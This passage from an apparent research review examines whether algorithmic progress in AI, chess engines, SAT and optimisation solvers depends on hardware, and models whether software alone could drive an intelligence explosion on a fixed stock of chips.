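From published results, Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold compute gain when it appeared. In English-to-French translation, the smaller of the original transformers needed 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, while the best earlier single-network system needed 7.7 × 10^19, about 23 times as much. The larger transformer matched an ensemble that had needed about 52 times as much compute. Sanderson and colleagues also classify later attention and mixture-of-experts designs as compute-dependent, with gains of up to 11-fold. The compute-independent changes they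 studied each gave less than a twofold gain.

They then trained models with about 50 million and 110 million weights. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention shares part of the calculation to save memory. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic as ordinary attention in an order that suits the chip's memory. The table shows the compute-equivalent gains. A number below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

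| Change | 50 million weights | 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two changes did better in the larger model, as the theory predicts, though they only roughly matched the baseline. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half. Sanderson and colleagues call this decline slight and still count these changes as independent of compute, but the figures fit the conclusion that some gains grow with scale and others shrink.

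The experiment is too small to establish either trend. It used only two model sizes, and each run lasted 50,000 steps, while a full run takes about 600,000. The results are also inconsistent, because in the larger model multi-query and sparse attention both ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should give them gains above 1.

### Do newer improvements grow with scale?

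*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on new designs. Its most successful method starts training with a shallower transformer and deepens it partway through by copying some of its layers. The gain over a standard transformer rose from 1.30-fold at 10^18 FLOP to 1.55-fold at 10^20. The gain from a smaller change, which rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back an earlier signal, rose from 1.12-fold to 1.25-fold. Simply making the transformer deeper gave a constant gain of about 1.08-fold.

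Chen and colleagues also trained a growing model with 7.4 billion weights, using about eight times the compute of the largest run behind their formula. Its loss was slightly lower than the formula predicted. They estimate that it was 1.8 times as efficient as a standard transformer and that this ratio would rise to 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP. They still had to extrapolate the standard transformer's performance, but the test was at a far larger scale than the LSTM experiments.

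These gains grow slowly. A hundredfold increase in compute made the growing model's advantage about 1.2 times larger. The exponents Gundlach and colleagues measured imply that the same increase makes the transformer's advantage over the LSTM about six times larger.

Chen and colleagues found that careful tuning was essential. When they trained one of the new designs with settings chosen for a standard transformer, the improvement in its exponent disappeared. Poorly chosen settings could have worsened an LSTM's exponent in the same way.

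Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents of current language models are fixed by general features, such as how the models turn scores into probabilities and how their layers combine results. In their view, changes to the design or data alter only the constants in the scaling law. This fits the nearly parallel lines for the retro and modern transformers, but not the results of Chen and colleagues. Liu and Gore allow that a different class of models could have better exponents, so another change as important as the one from the LSTM to the transformer would not contradict their argument.

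The size of the gain from mixture of experts is also disputed. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as constant, at about twofold. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both, the gain was still growing as compute increased. If either study is right, the table for 2023 gives too little weight to scale-dependent changes.

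### Data and reinforcement learning

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, but Patel and Han did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined seven model designs with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, on a set of fairly easy tests, switching from the oldest collection to the newest was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, while switching from the oldest design to the newest was worth a 3.7-fold increase, or about 24% a year.

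All the designs were transformers, and Patel and Han chose the best balance of model size and data for each one. Their experiment therefore leaves out both large scale-dependent changes. The low figure for designs supports the view that the other changes were modest, at least in small models.

The gain from data might shrink at larger scales. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can learn from almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same passages many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped with little compute but did harm with enough. But the designs may provide more than a 3.7-fold gain in large models, because many of them prevent failures that occur only in long training runs on many chips. Patel and Han didn't test either possibility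 at large scale.

No comparable measurement exists for reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent progress. Forethought expects the gains from reinforcement learning to grow with scale, because a model that almost never solves a problem has almost nothing to learn from. Studies also find that small models stop improving early. But reinforcement learning comes after data selection and pretraining, so an experiment to test this would have to separate its effect from theirs at every scale. The experiment would also need a good test of how well the model handles unfamiliar tasks, and Forethought knows of no accepted one.

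## Are algorithms adapted to the hardware of their time?

Programmers may tend to invent whatever suits the computers they have, which would help explain why the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. This could be tested by running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Large language models are too recent and too big for this test, since no computer from 2000 could have trained one. But chess programs and some mathematical software have been used for the same tasks for decades, and many old versions still run.

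### Chess

A hardware overhang is computing power that better software could suddenly put to use. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the blogger hippke estimated how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software.

hippke tested Stockfish 8, a program from 2016. Instead of finding old computers, hippke limited how many positions Stockfish could examine, had it play thousands of games against slower versions of itself and older programs, and used published speed tests to match each limit to a computer from the past. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. Kasparov's rating was about 2,850. Stockfish 8 reached that level with 68 million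 instructions per second, and a desktop computer with a 486 processor from 1994 could carry out 70 million.

Three years before Deep Blue's victory, an ordinary desktop computer was already fast enough to play like the world champion and lacked only the software. At its widest, the gap between old and new programs equaled slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times the compute. The gap was narrower at the speeds of even older computers, which examine too few positions for any program to play well. hippke also kept the amount of memory constant, which may have overstated how well the oldest machines could play.

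Leela Chess Zero, a program that evaluates positions with a neural network, performed worse on slow computers than Stockfish 8, needing about twice as much compute to reach a rating of 3,000.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed answering the question with two matches between an old chess program and a new one. In the first, the old program runs on its original hardware, and the experimenter finds the least compute the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old program needs to compete. If the new program can win with 1% of the old hardware's compute, but the old program needs 10,000 times the modern hardware's compute, then the new program is 100 times more efficient at the scale the old one was designed for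 and 10,000 times more efficient at modern scale. The extra factor of 100 comes from adaptation to faster computers.

Christiano later applied this idea to hippke's measurements. With modern software, the winner of the 1995 computer chess championship could have won using about 50 times less compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. Hardware progress was therefore more important for reaching the 1995 level of play, but software progress was more important for reaching the 2015 level, because faster computers could hardly bring the old programs up to that level at all.

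Christiano chose Stockfish 8 partly because it doesn't use a neural network. A network's weights come from training on modern chips, so an old computer that runs the network still benefits from modern hardware. One participant discussing Christiano's proposal cited KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. On a single processor core with almost no search, KataGo plays at a level that older programs can't reach even on large clusters. The participant credited this mainly to hardware that had made neural networks practical.

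*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) reports 1,000 games between Rebel 6, a chess program from the 1990s, and a then-current version of Stockfish. Rebel lost every game, so the result didn't show how much worse it was. hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much compute to match the new one, but good desktop processors had become only about eight times faster at running Stockfish in those years.

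From the Elo ratings, hippke concluded that compute explained 30–50% of the progress and algorithms 50–70%. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points on a computer eight times faster. The two versions were 379 points apart on an independent rating list and 631 points apart in the developers' own tests, and hippke divided 189 by each gap to get compute's share. But both gaps come from games on equal hardware, so they measure only the software gain, not total progress. If the software and hardware gains simply add up, algorithms contributed 67% or 77% of the total. The 32-fold and eightfold figures give 62% on a logarithmic scale. All of these results come from games lasting 30 seconds or less.

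### Logic problems

A SAT solver looks for values of yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions, or proves that none exist. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared three solvers from 1996 to 2003 with three from 2016 to 2019 on the same 200 problems. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem on a computer from 1999, and the same on one from 2019. The table shows, for each group, how many problems at least one solver could solve.

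| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers | 124 | 198 |

Replacing only the computer added 37 problems, and so did replacing only the solvers. If the two improvements were independent, replacing both would have added 74, but it added 111. The difference is the interaction term:

198 − 124 − 124 + 87 = 37

These last 37 problems needed both the new solvers and the new computer. As with scale-dependent algorithms, how they share the credit depends on which is counted first. Counting the computer first credits it with 37 problems and the solvers with 74, and counting the solvers first reverses the figures.

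The interaction is even larger for the average solver. The old solvers averaged 53 solved problems on the old computer and 80 on the new one, while the new solvers averaged 94 and 191. About half of the total gain came from using the new solvers and the new computer together.

The interaction here remains if we multiply the gains instead of adding them. That change can make an interaction disappear, since two improvements that each double a program's speed quadruple it together, which looks like an interaction only if we add the gains. Here, moving the old solvers to the new computer multiplied the number of problems solved by 1.43, and so did replacing them with the new solvers on the old computer. Multiplying the two gains predicts 177 problems, well below the actual 198.

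Some individual results look like adaptation. MapleSat19, which won a major solver competition in 2019, solved 195 problems on the new computer, more than any other solver. On the old one it solved only 77, fewer than the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware. Grasp, from 1996, was the best of the old solvers on the old computer, with 73 problems, but solved only three more on a computer made 20 years later.

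The relative contributions of newer solvers and newer computers might be different for other problems. Fichte and colleagues chose a set of problems that were neither too hard for the old solvers nor trivial for the new ones. They also left out solvers that use several processor cores at once, which would have gained more from the new computer.

### Planning problems

Companies use optimisation software to find the best plan within limits, such as the most profitable mix of products a factory can make with its machines. This is called linear programming when the quantities can be fractions and the relationships are proportional. Mixed-integer programming is harder because some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send.

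Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared the best commercial programs from around 2001 with those from around 2020. They found that computers had become about 20 times faster at this kind of work. On the same modern computer, the new programs were about nine times faster than the old ones at linear problems and 50 times faster at mixed-integer problems. They multiplied the hardware and software speedups to get totals of about 180 for linear problems and 1,000 for mixed-integer problems.

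Multiplying the hardware and software speedups assumes that new programs would gain as much from a new computer as old ones do. Koch and colleagues couldn't test this properly, because many modern programs won't run on a computer from 2001. For nine mixed-integer problems, they compared old programs on an old computer with new programs on a new one, and the speedups ranged from 33-fold to almost 44,000-fold. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the total speedup for mixed-integer problems since the early 2000s between a thousandfold and a millionfold.

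These averages also leave out the problems that the old programs couldn't solve. In a standard collection of 240 mixed-integer problems, the old programs failed to solve 149 within a day, even on a modern computer. The new programs typically solved these in less than two minutes. Dividing a day by that time would give a speedup of about 830, but Koch and colleagues consider this figure misleading because it depends on the time limit. By changing the limit and the penalty for failure, they could get average speedups from 37 to more than 8,000.

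Improvements in software can also make improvements in hardware less useful. A mixed-integer solver splits a problem into cases, such as "at most three trucks" and "at least four", and keeps splitting those until it has found the best answer. Researchers have worked mainly on reducing the number of cases, while chip makers have added processor cores, which help by working on many cases at once. If a better solver can handle the problem without splitting it, most of the extra cores are of little use. Koch and colleagues conclude that progress in each area now reinforces progress in the other less than it used to.

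### Why would algorithms keep pace with chips?

In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson asked why algorithms seemed to improve at about the same rate as hardware. Huge companies develop chips through coordinated research, while algorithms come from many small groups that borrow from one another. Hanson thought it would be a strange coincidence if such different processes advanced equally fast.

Hanson was using early results from Katja Grace's research for MIRI, and MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* mentions the earlier discussion. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) estimated that algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware to progress on the tasks in the report. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and roughly half of that seemed to come from hardware. Grace found a similar split for Go. The largest number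 anyone had factored into primes grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades, while computing power grew 10,000-fold, but Grace couldn't tell how much of the increase in digits was due to hardware.

Hanson considered several possible common causes. Digital technologies might be unusually easy to improve because people can reason about them precisely, but many improve more slowly. Chip designers and algorithm researchers might both benefit from better programming tools, though neither group gives the tools much of the credit. Better algorithms might make each new generation of chips possible. Hanson hadn't heard chip makers say this, but a reader pointed out that modern chips have too many parts for people to lay out and check without specialised software.

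Hanson thought the most plausible explanation was that hardware determines how fast algorithms improve. Researchers with faster computers can test more ideas and use algorithms that were impractical before. Suppose an old algorithm takes *n*² steps to process *n* items, and a new one takes 1,000 × *n* × log₂ *n*. With 1,000 items the new algorithm is ten times slower, and it becomes faster only above about 14,000. With a million items it is 50 times faster. Someone could have invented it decades before computers could handle enough items to make it worthwhile.

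If Hanson's explanation is right, algorithms that work one step at a time should improve more slowly after 2013, because the speed of single processor cores had stopped growing quickly by then, while parallel algorithms should keep improving. The history of linear programming fits this reasonably well. According to earlier research that Koch and colleagues cite, computers and algorithms each made linear programming about 1,000 times faster between 1987 and 2001. Over the next two decades, computers made it only 20 times faster and algorithms only nine times, so both slowed. Mixed-integer programming fits less well. Its algorithms improved by about 22% a year from 2001 to 2020, compared with roughly 30% a year from 1991 to 2007 in an earlier comparison that used different problems. Koch and colleagues wrote that hardware speedups had mostly stalled but every new release still brought significant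 algorithmic gains.

The coincidence may also be weaker than it looked. One of Hanson's examples was a production-planning task that computers solved 43 million times faster after 15 years. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000, which means the algorithms' speed doubled about every year. In the regular competitions for SAT solvers, however, Grace found improvements of only 5–15% a year. Grace trusts competitions more because their organisers choose the task before they know the results, whereas people tend to quote the production-planning task because its progress was so spectacular.

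Grace generally estimates software progress by subtracting the hardware contribution from the total, which can credit the whole interaction between hardware and software to software. In the table of SAT results, using the old solvers to measure the hardware gain would credit algorithms with 74 of the 111 extra problems, even though the new solvers solved only 37 more than the old ones on the old computer.

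*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes 49–94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. It also finds that steady progress in these fields required exponential growth in compute, so hardware's share of the improvement depends on how fast compute was growing at the time.

### The hardware lottery

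Chips can also influence which algorithms people develop. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. By 1989 researchers already had backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight should change during training, and a type of network well suited to images. But most of the field didn't accept deep networks, which have many layers, until decades later. Deep networks depend on multiplying large tables of numbers, which the general processors of the time did slowly. Graphics processors were much better at it, but companies had developed them for video games, and researchers only began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores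 to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

Hooker worries that as chips become more specialised, it will be harder for research ideas that don't suit them to succeed. A new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so companies design for methods that already have customers. Capsule networks, an experimental design for image recognition that keeps better track of how the parts of an object fit together, run reasonably well on general processors but very badly on chips built for the usual kinds of network. The results of comparing the two designs on those chips will therefore depend as much on the hardware as on the designs themselves.

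The weakness of this argument is that nobody can rerun history with different chips. Neural networks turned out to be a good idea that had lacked suitable hardware, but many other neglected ideas were probably just bad. The available hardware put capsule networks at a disadvantage, but they might have lost to other methods even on hardware that suited them.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws different advice from much of the same history. AI researchers repeatedly built human knowledge, such as rules about good chess positions or the shape of the vocal tract, into their programs. This helped at first, but other researchers then overtook them with general methods that could use more compute, especially search and learning. Sutton attributes this to the rapidly falling cost of computation, which soon makes a method designed for today's computers out of date. He therefore advises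 researchers to prefer methods that keep improving as computers do.

Algorithms still matter on this view, though it is sometimes taken to mean that only hardware does. Search and learning are themselves algorithms, and a program made of fixed rules gains little from a faster computer. hippke's experiment also complicates Sutton's chess example. Deep Blue won by searching an enormous number of positions on special hardware. Stockfish 8 searches too, but its programmers also wrote detailed rules for judging positions, and it could play at the same level on a 1994 desktop because its software was better.

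Sutton and Hooker disagree mainly about how much luck is involved. Sutton thinks general methods win because compute gets cheaper, while Hooker's history suggests that it depends on which kind of compute does. Neural networks were already general learning methods in 1990, but they needed a type of chip that almost nobody was making for them.

### Designing software and chips together

FlashAttention, an attention program that Sanderson and colleagues tested, is designed for graphics processors. A graphics processor has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory close to its arithmetic circuits. For a text of 8,192 tokens, a straightforward attention program calculates a table of about 67 million relevance scores. The table is too big for the fast memory, so the chip writes it to main memory and reads it back more than once, and the arithmetic circuits are idle for much of that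 time.

FlashAttention avoids storing the whole table:

1. It loads a small block of the text into fast memory and calculates only the scores for that block.
2. It turns the scores into weights and adds up the weighted information. It can't finish the average yet, because that requires the total of all the weights, so it keeps running totals.
3. It loads the next block and updates the totals. If a new score is much larger than the earlier ones, it rescales them to keep the numbers within a workable range.
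4. After the last block, it divides the weighted sum by the total weight and writes only the result to main memory.

Suppose the first block has weights of 1 and 3 for the values 10 and 20. The running totals are a weight of 4 and a weighted sum of 70. The next block has a weight of 4 for the value 5, which brings the totals to 8 and 90, so the average is 90/8, or 11.25. Processing all three values at once gives the same answer.

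During training, FlashAttention recalculates scores that an ordinary program would have stored. It performs more operations but usually finishes sooner, because modern chips can often calculate a number faster than they can fetch it from memory. Judged by FLOP count, it would look slightly worse than the ordinary program. It would have little advantage on a chip with a huge amount of fast memory.

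Chip makers also adapt their chips to algorithms. AI chips now include circuits designed for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and the Taalas chip goes further because it is built for a single model. The matrix circuits in turn give researchers a reason to express new ideas as matrix multiplications.

Optimisation software is now going through a similar change. Koch and colleagues knew of no leading program that used graphics processors in 2020. The standard methods work with tables that consist mostly of zeros, and their calculations are hard to divide among the thousands of small circuits in a graphics processor. *cuPDLPx* (2025) describes a linear programming solver built for these chips. The solver belongs to a family of methods that start with a rough plan and set a penalty for breaking each limit, such as the hours available on a machine. In each round, it multiplies the table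 by the plan to see which limits the plan breaks, and raises the penalties for those limits. It then multiplies the table by the penalties to improve the plan. This can take many more rounds than a standard method, but a graphics processor can do each round quickly. The family grew out of a 2011 algorithm that its inventors applied to image processing, and it became a serious competitor in linear programming partly because chips had changed.

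### The video-game argument

The engineer Jacob Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) that programmers quickly find the best use for each new chip, so existing hardware should never have much unused potential. The essay disputes the idea that an AGI could make itself vastly more intelligent within days. Cannell's evidence is the history of video games. Every few years, a new generation of hardware brought several times more speed and memory. Developers could have used it to run their old games faster, but writing new kinds of software that the old machines couldn't have run was usually better. Each generation made new improvements possible, and good programmers found them within a few years.

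Cannell adds that programmers exhausted the possibilities of the early Atari consoles long ago. No programmer could get a modern game engine to run on one, or even on a graphics card from 2000. Cannell expects AI to be similar. Neural networks resemble a solution that evolution found repeatedly, and chip makers increasingly design for them, so a radically better algorithm for the same chips is unlikely.

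The swap experiments support only part of this. Old hardware did limit what new software could do, and MapleSat19 seems to have suited only modern computers. But software didn't catch up with the hardware within a few years. Programmers in 1994 had good reason to write a strong chess program for the 486, yet their programs fell short of what it could do by a factor of 100 or more. The SAT solvers of 2016 to 2019 also solved many problems on a 1999 computer that solvers from its own era couldn't. Video games may be a special case, because developers could see at once whether a game looked better, and a large market rewarded them for it. However, later chess programmers could test their ideas on much faster computers, so it isn't clear that anyone in 1994 could have found the same improvements.

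Cannell mentions possible further software gains of a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten), though much of that might be necessary just to reach powerful AGI. One commenter expected software alone to bring a 10- to 1,000-fold improvement before progress had to wait for new hardware. A participant in another debate about AGI forecasts argued that programmers may adapt their software to current hardware, but new algorithms could still unpredictably change the amount of hardware AGI needs by more than 20 orders of magnitude.

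How plausible it is that better algorithms could reduce the compute needed for AGI by 20 orders of magnitude depends on the starting point. Davidson's median estimate for training AGI with 2020 algorithms was 10^36 FLOP. Twenty orders of magnitude less is 10^16 FLOP, which a good AI chip can perform in about ten seconds. It is hard to believe that anyone could train an AGI in that time. But such a reduction is easy to imagine if we start from a brute-force search like AIXI(tl).

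Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* puts the training compute for human-level AGI at 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, based on how much computation a human brain might do in its first 32 years. That is 10 to 12 orders of magnitude below Davidson's median. If Davidson is right about the algorithms of 2020 and the brain is a fair guide to what is possible, software still had enormous room for improvement. But Cannell argues that current methods are already about as efficient as the brain, which would mean there was much less room than Davidson's estimate implies.

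Koch and colleagues observe that when a mixed-integer problem goes from unsolvable to solved, the cause is almost always a better algorithm, and faster computers mainly help afterwards. This gives some support to the view that AGI will depend on a new idea. But we can't use it to estimate how much hardware such an idea would save, because the old programs never finished, so there is no earlier running time to compare with.

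## Could AI keep improving through software alone if the stock of chips stopped growing?

Finding a better algorithm takes both research labour, meaning thinking up ideas and programming them, and compute to test them. If chip production stopped tomorrow, AI companies couldn't add physical compute, but they could still add labour, because AI systems already do some of it and a more efficient model lets the same chips run more copies. How long software kept improving would therefore depend on how well labour can replace compute in research.

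Testing takes a lot of compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into the final training runs of its public models, while the rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly affect those models. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have to divide it among experiments, final training runs, AI researchers and paying customers.

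### How well can labour replace compute?

Economists use production functions, formulas that relate output to inputs, to answer this kind of question. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

*F* = (*γ* × *K*^*r* + (1 − *γ*) × *L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), with *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*F* is research output, *K* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is labour. The weight *γ*, between 0 and 1, determines how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When *σ* is 0, researchers need the two in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without extra compute. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*).

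Suppose AI increases research labour 100-fold while compute stays at 1, and the two have equal weights of 0.5. If *σ* is 0.5, then *r* is −1 and output is:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98

More labour only shrinks the 0.5/100 term toward zero, so output can never more than double. If *σ* is 1, output rises by a factor of the square root of 100, which is 10. If *σ* is 2, *r* is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

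| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

Below an elasticity of 1, the fixed stock of chips always puts a ceiling on output, and the weights affect how high it is. At 0.5, the ceiling is 1/*γ* times the starting output, where *γ* is the weight on compute, so a weight of 0.1 would allow a tenfold increase and a weight of 0.9 almost none. If companies spend research money efficiently, each input's weight at the starting point equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues don't know those shares, because the companies don't publish them.

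The calculation also assumes that AI can do every part of a researcher's job. If AI made nine-tenths of a project instantaneous and people had to do the remaining tenth at their old speed, the project would go only ten times faster, however many copies of the AI were running. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates two effects of better technology, which lets a given amount of compute do more AI research and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. But the paper's model leaves out limits on experimental and training compute, so even if it produces an intelligence explosion, a shortage of chips could still hold research back.

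### When research speeds itself up

Whitfill and Wu connect research output to the quality of algorithms, *A*, with a second formula:

rate of improvement in *A* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*

The constant *θ* sets the overall pace. *φ* describes how past progress affects the search for new ideas. If *φ* is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. *λ* accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. At a *λ* of 0.5, quadrupling research output only doubles the rate of improvement.

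Once an AI can fully replace a human researcher, the labour available becomes:

*L* = *H* + *A* × *K*ᵢ / *c*

*H* is human labour, *K*ᵢ is the compute set aside for running AI researchers, and *c* is the compute each one needs at the starting level of efficiency. When *A* doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who may find the next improvement sooner, so software could speed up its own progress on a fixed stock of chips.

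Whitfill and Wu then work out when the percentage growth of *A* would keep rising without limit, which they call an intelligence explosion:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | *φ* > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | *φ* + (1 − *γ*) × *λ* > 1 |
| Above 1 | *φ* + *λ* > 1 |

If *φ* is 0.5, *λ* is 0.7 and the weights are equal, algorithms improve explosively only when the elasticity is above 1, which makes the sum 1.2. When the elasticity is exactly 1, the sum is 0.85, which is too low. When it is below 1, improvement isn't explosive because *φ* is less than 1.

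Whitfill and Wu find it implausible that *φ* is above 1, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI. They find the condition that applies when the elasticity is above 1 much more plausible. A 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found that *φ* + *λ* might exceed 1, though its evidence was mixed. So the argument over a software-only explosion depends heavily on the elasticity.

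Even if the condition for an explosion isn't met, algorithms can keep improving for a long time, though by smaller and smaller percentages.

### What four companies' spending suggests

To estimate the elasticity, *σ*, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If the companies used a lot more compute per employee, they could presumably replace one with the other fairly easily. In the formula, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute raises compute per employee by *σ*%.

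With 27 yearly observations, the estimated elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute was 2.58. At that value and with equal weights on the two inputs, 100 times the labour would raise research output about 35-fold with no new chips.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. For example, 10^24 FLOP is enough for ten full-size tests of a model that takes 10^23 FLOP to train, but only a tenth of a test if the model takes 10^25. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

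Both calculations describe the same behaviour by the companies. When compute is measured in FLOP, its price fell and companies bought far more of it, so labour's share of the cost fell, as happens when compute replaces labour. When compute is measured in near-frontier experiments, its price rose faster than wages because models grew so fast. Labour's share then fell because the companies kept paying for increasingly expensive experiments, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

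The data can't settle which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024, when its research compute was said to be a third of its training compute, and applied it to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result. OpenAI used nine times as much compute that year for experiments and other unreleased training as for final runs, according to You's estimate. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the elasticity estimates if the true ratio was constant, but it could make both unreliable if the true ratio changed over the decade.

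The higher estimate isn't very stable either. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line. That matters for whether growth can continue without limit, but much less for the next few years. At 0.89, 100 times the labour still raises output about sevenfold, and output can rise more than 300-fold before it reaches its ceiling.

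The predicted effect of a halt in chip production also depends on the formula. If researchers need raw compute, a halt would stop the growth of an input that had been growing quickly, and labour would have to make up for it. If they need near-frontier experiments, the number they could run may hardly have grown before the halt, because models grew along with compute. After a halt, the largest models would stop growing too, so each experiment would stop needing more compute. Algorithms might then improve at something like their old pace, but millions of AI researchers wouldn't make them improve much faster.

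Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies should give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### A forecast in which compute sets the pace

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, assumes a pessimistic answer to this question. It forecasts the time horizon of AI agents, a measure developed at METR. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at software tasks that take people an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

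*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) extrapolates this trend. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes. Eight doublings at 218 days each would take 4.8 years and raise it to about 166 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. According to the paper, limits on compute should slow the trend somewhat, and more investment in algorithms should make up for part of the loss.

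Whitfill, Snodin and Becker make time horizon depend on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depend on the compute used in experiments, *E*:

rate of improvement in *A* is proportional to *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here a larger *β* means ideas get harder to find more quickly. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times that rate. Time horizon then grows in proportion to compute, because compute raises it directly through larger training runs and indirectly through better algorithms. If the growth rate of compute halved, time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every 7.

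If compute stopped growing, algorithms in this model would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. When *λ* and *β* are both 1, *A* rises by the same amount every year. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes two years and the one after that takes four.

To check part of the model, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared AI models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, adjusting for differences in the balance of model size and data. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line, and the slope was similar for both families. That supports the assumed link between compute and time horizon, although the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. The comparison doesn't test whether algorithmic progress depends on compute, because the algorithms didn't change within each family.

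The forecast combines this model with OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, the slowdown delays the date when AI agents reach a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. If the agents have to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

The forecast can't be used as evidence against a software-only takeoff, because the model rules one out by assumption. The main version has no term for labour, so adding AI researchers would not change its results. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such takeoff. In an appendix, they add human labour with an elasticity of 1. The result is unchanged if labour and compute slow down together, which is plausible for human staff because the same budgets pay for both. A joint slowdown is much less plausible for AI researchers, whose numbers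 can rise whenever a model becomes cheaper to run.

### Three ways for AI to speed up its own progress

In 2025, Forethought's researchers distinguished three feedback loops, in which AI could improve algorithms, design better chips, or help build more chips by running factories and robots. If the stock of chips stopped growing, only the software loop would remain, because better chip designs would not help if nobody could manufacture them.

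Better models can also lead to more hardware by earning revenue or attracting investment that the company spends on chips. Cunningham and colleagues represent the strength of each of these loops by a number. If the strengths add up to more than 1, progress becomes self-sustaining, meaning it speeds up without any outside increase in inputs.

For the software loop, they multiply three numbers:

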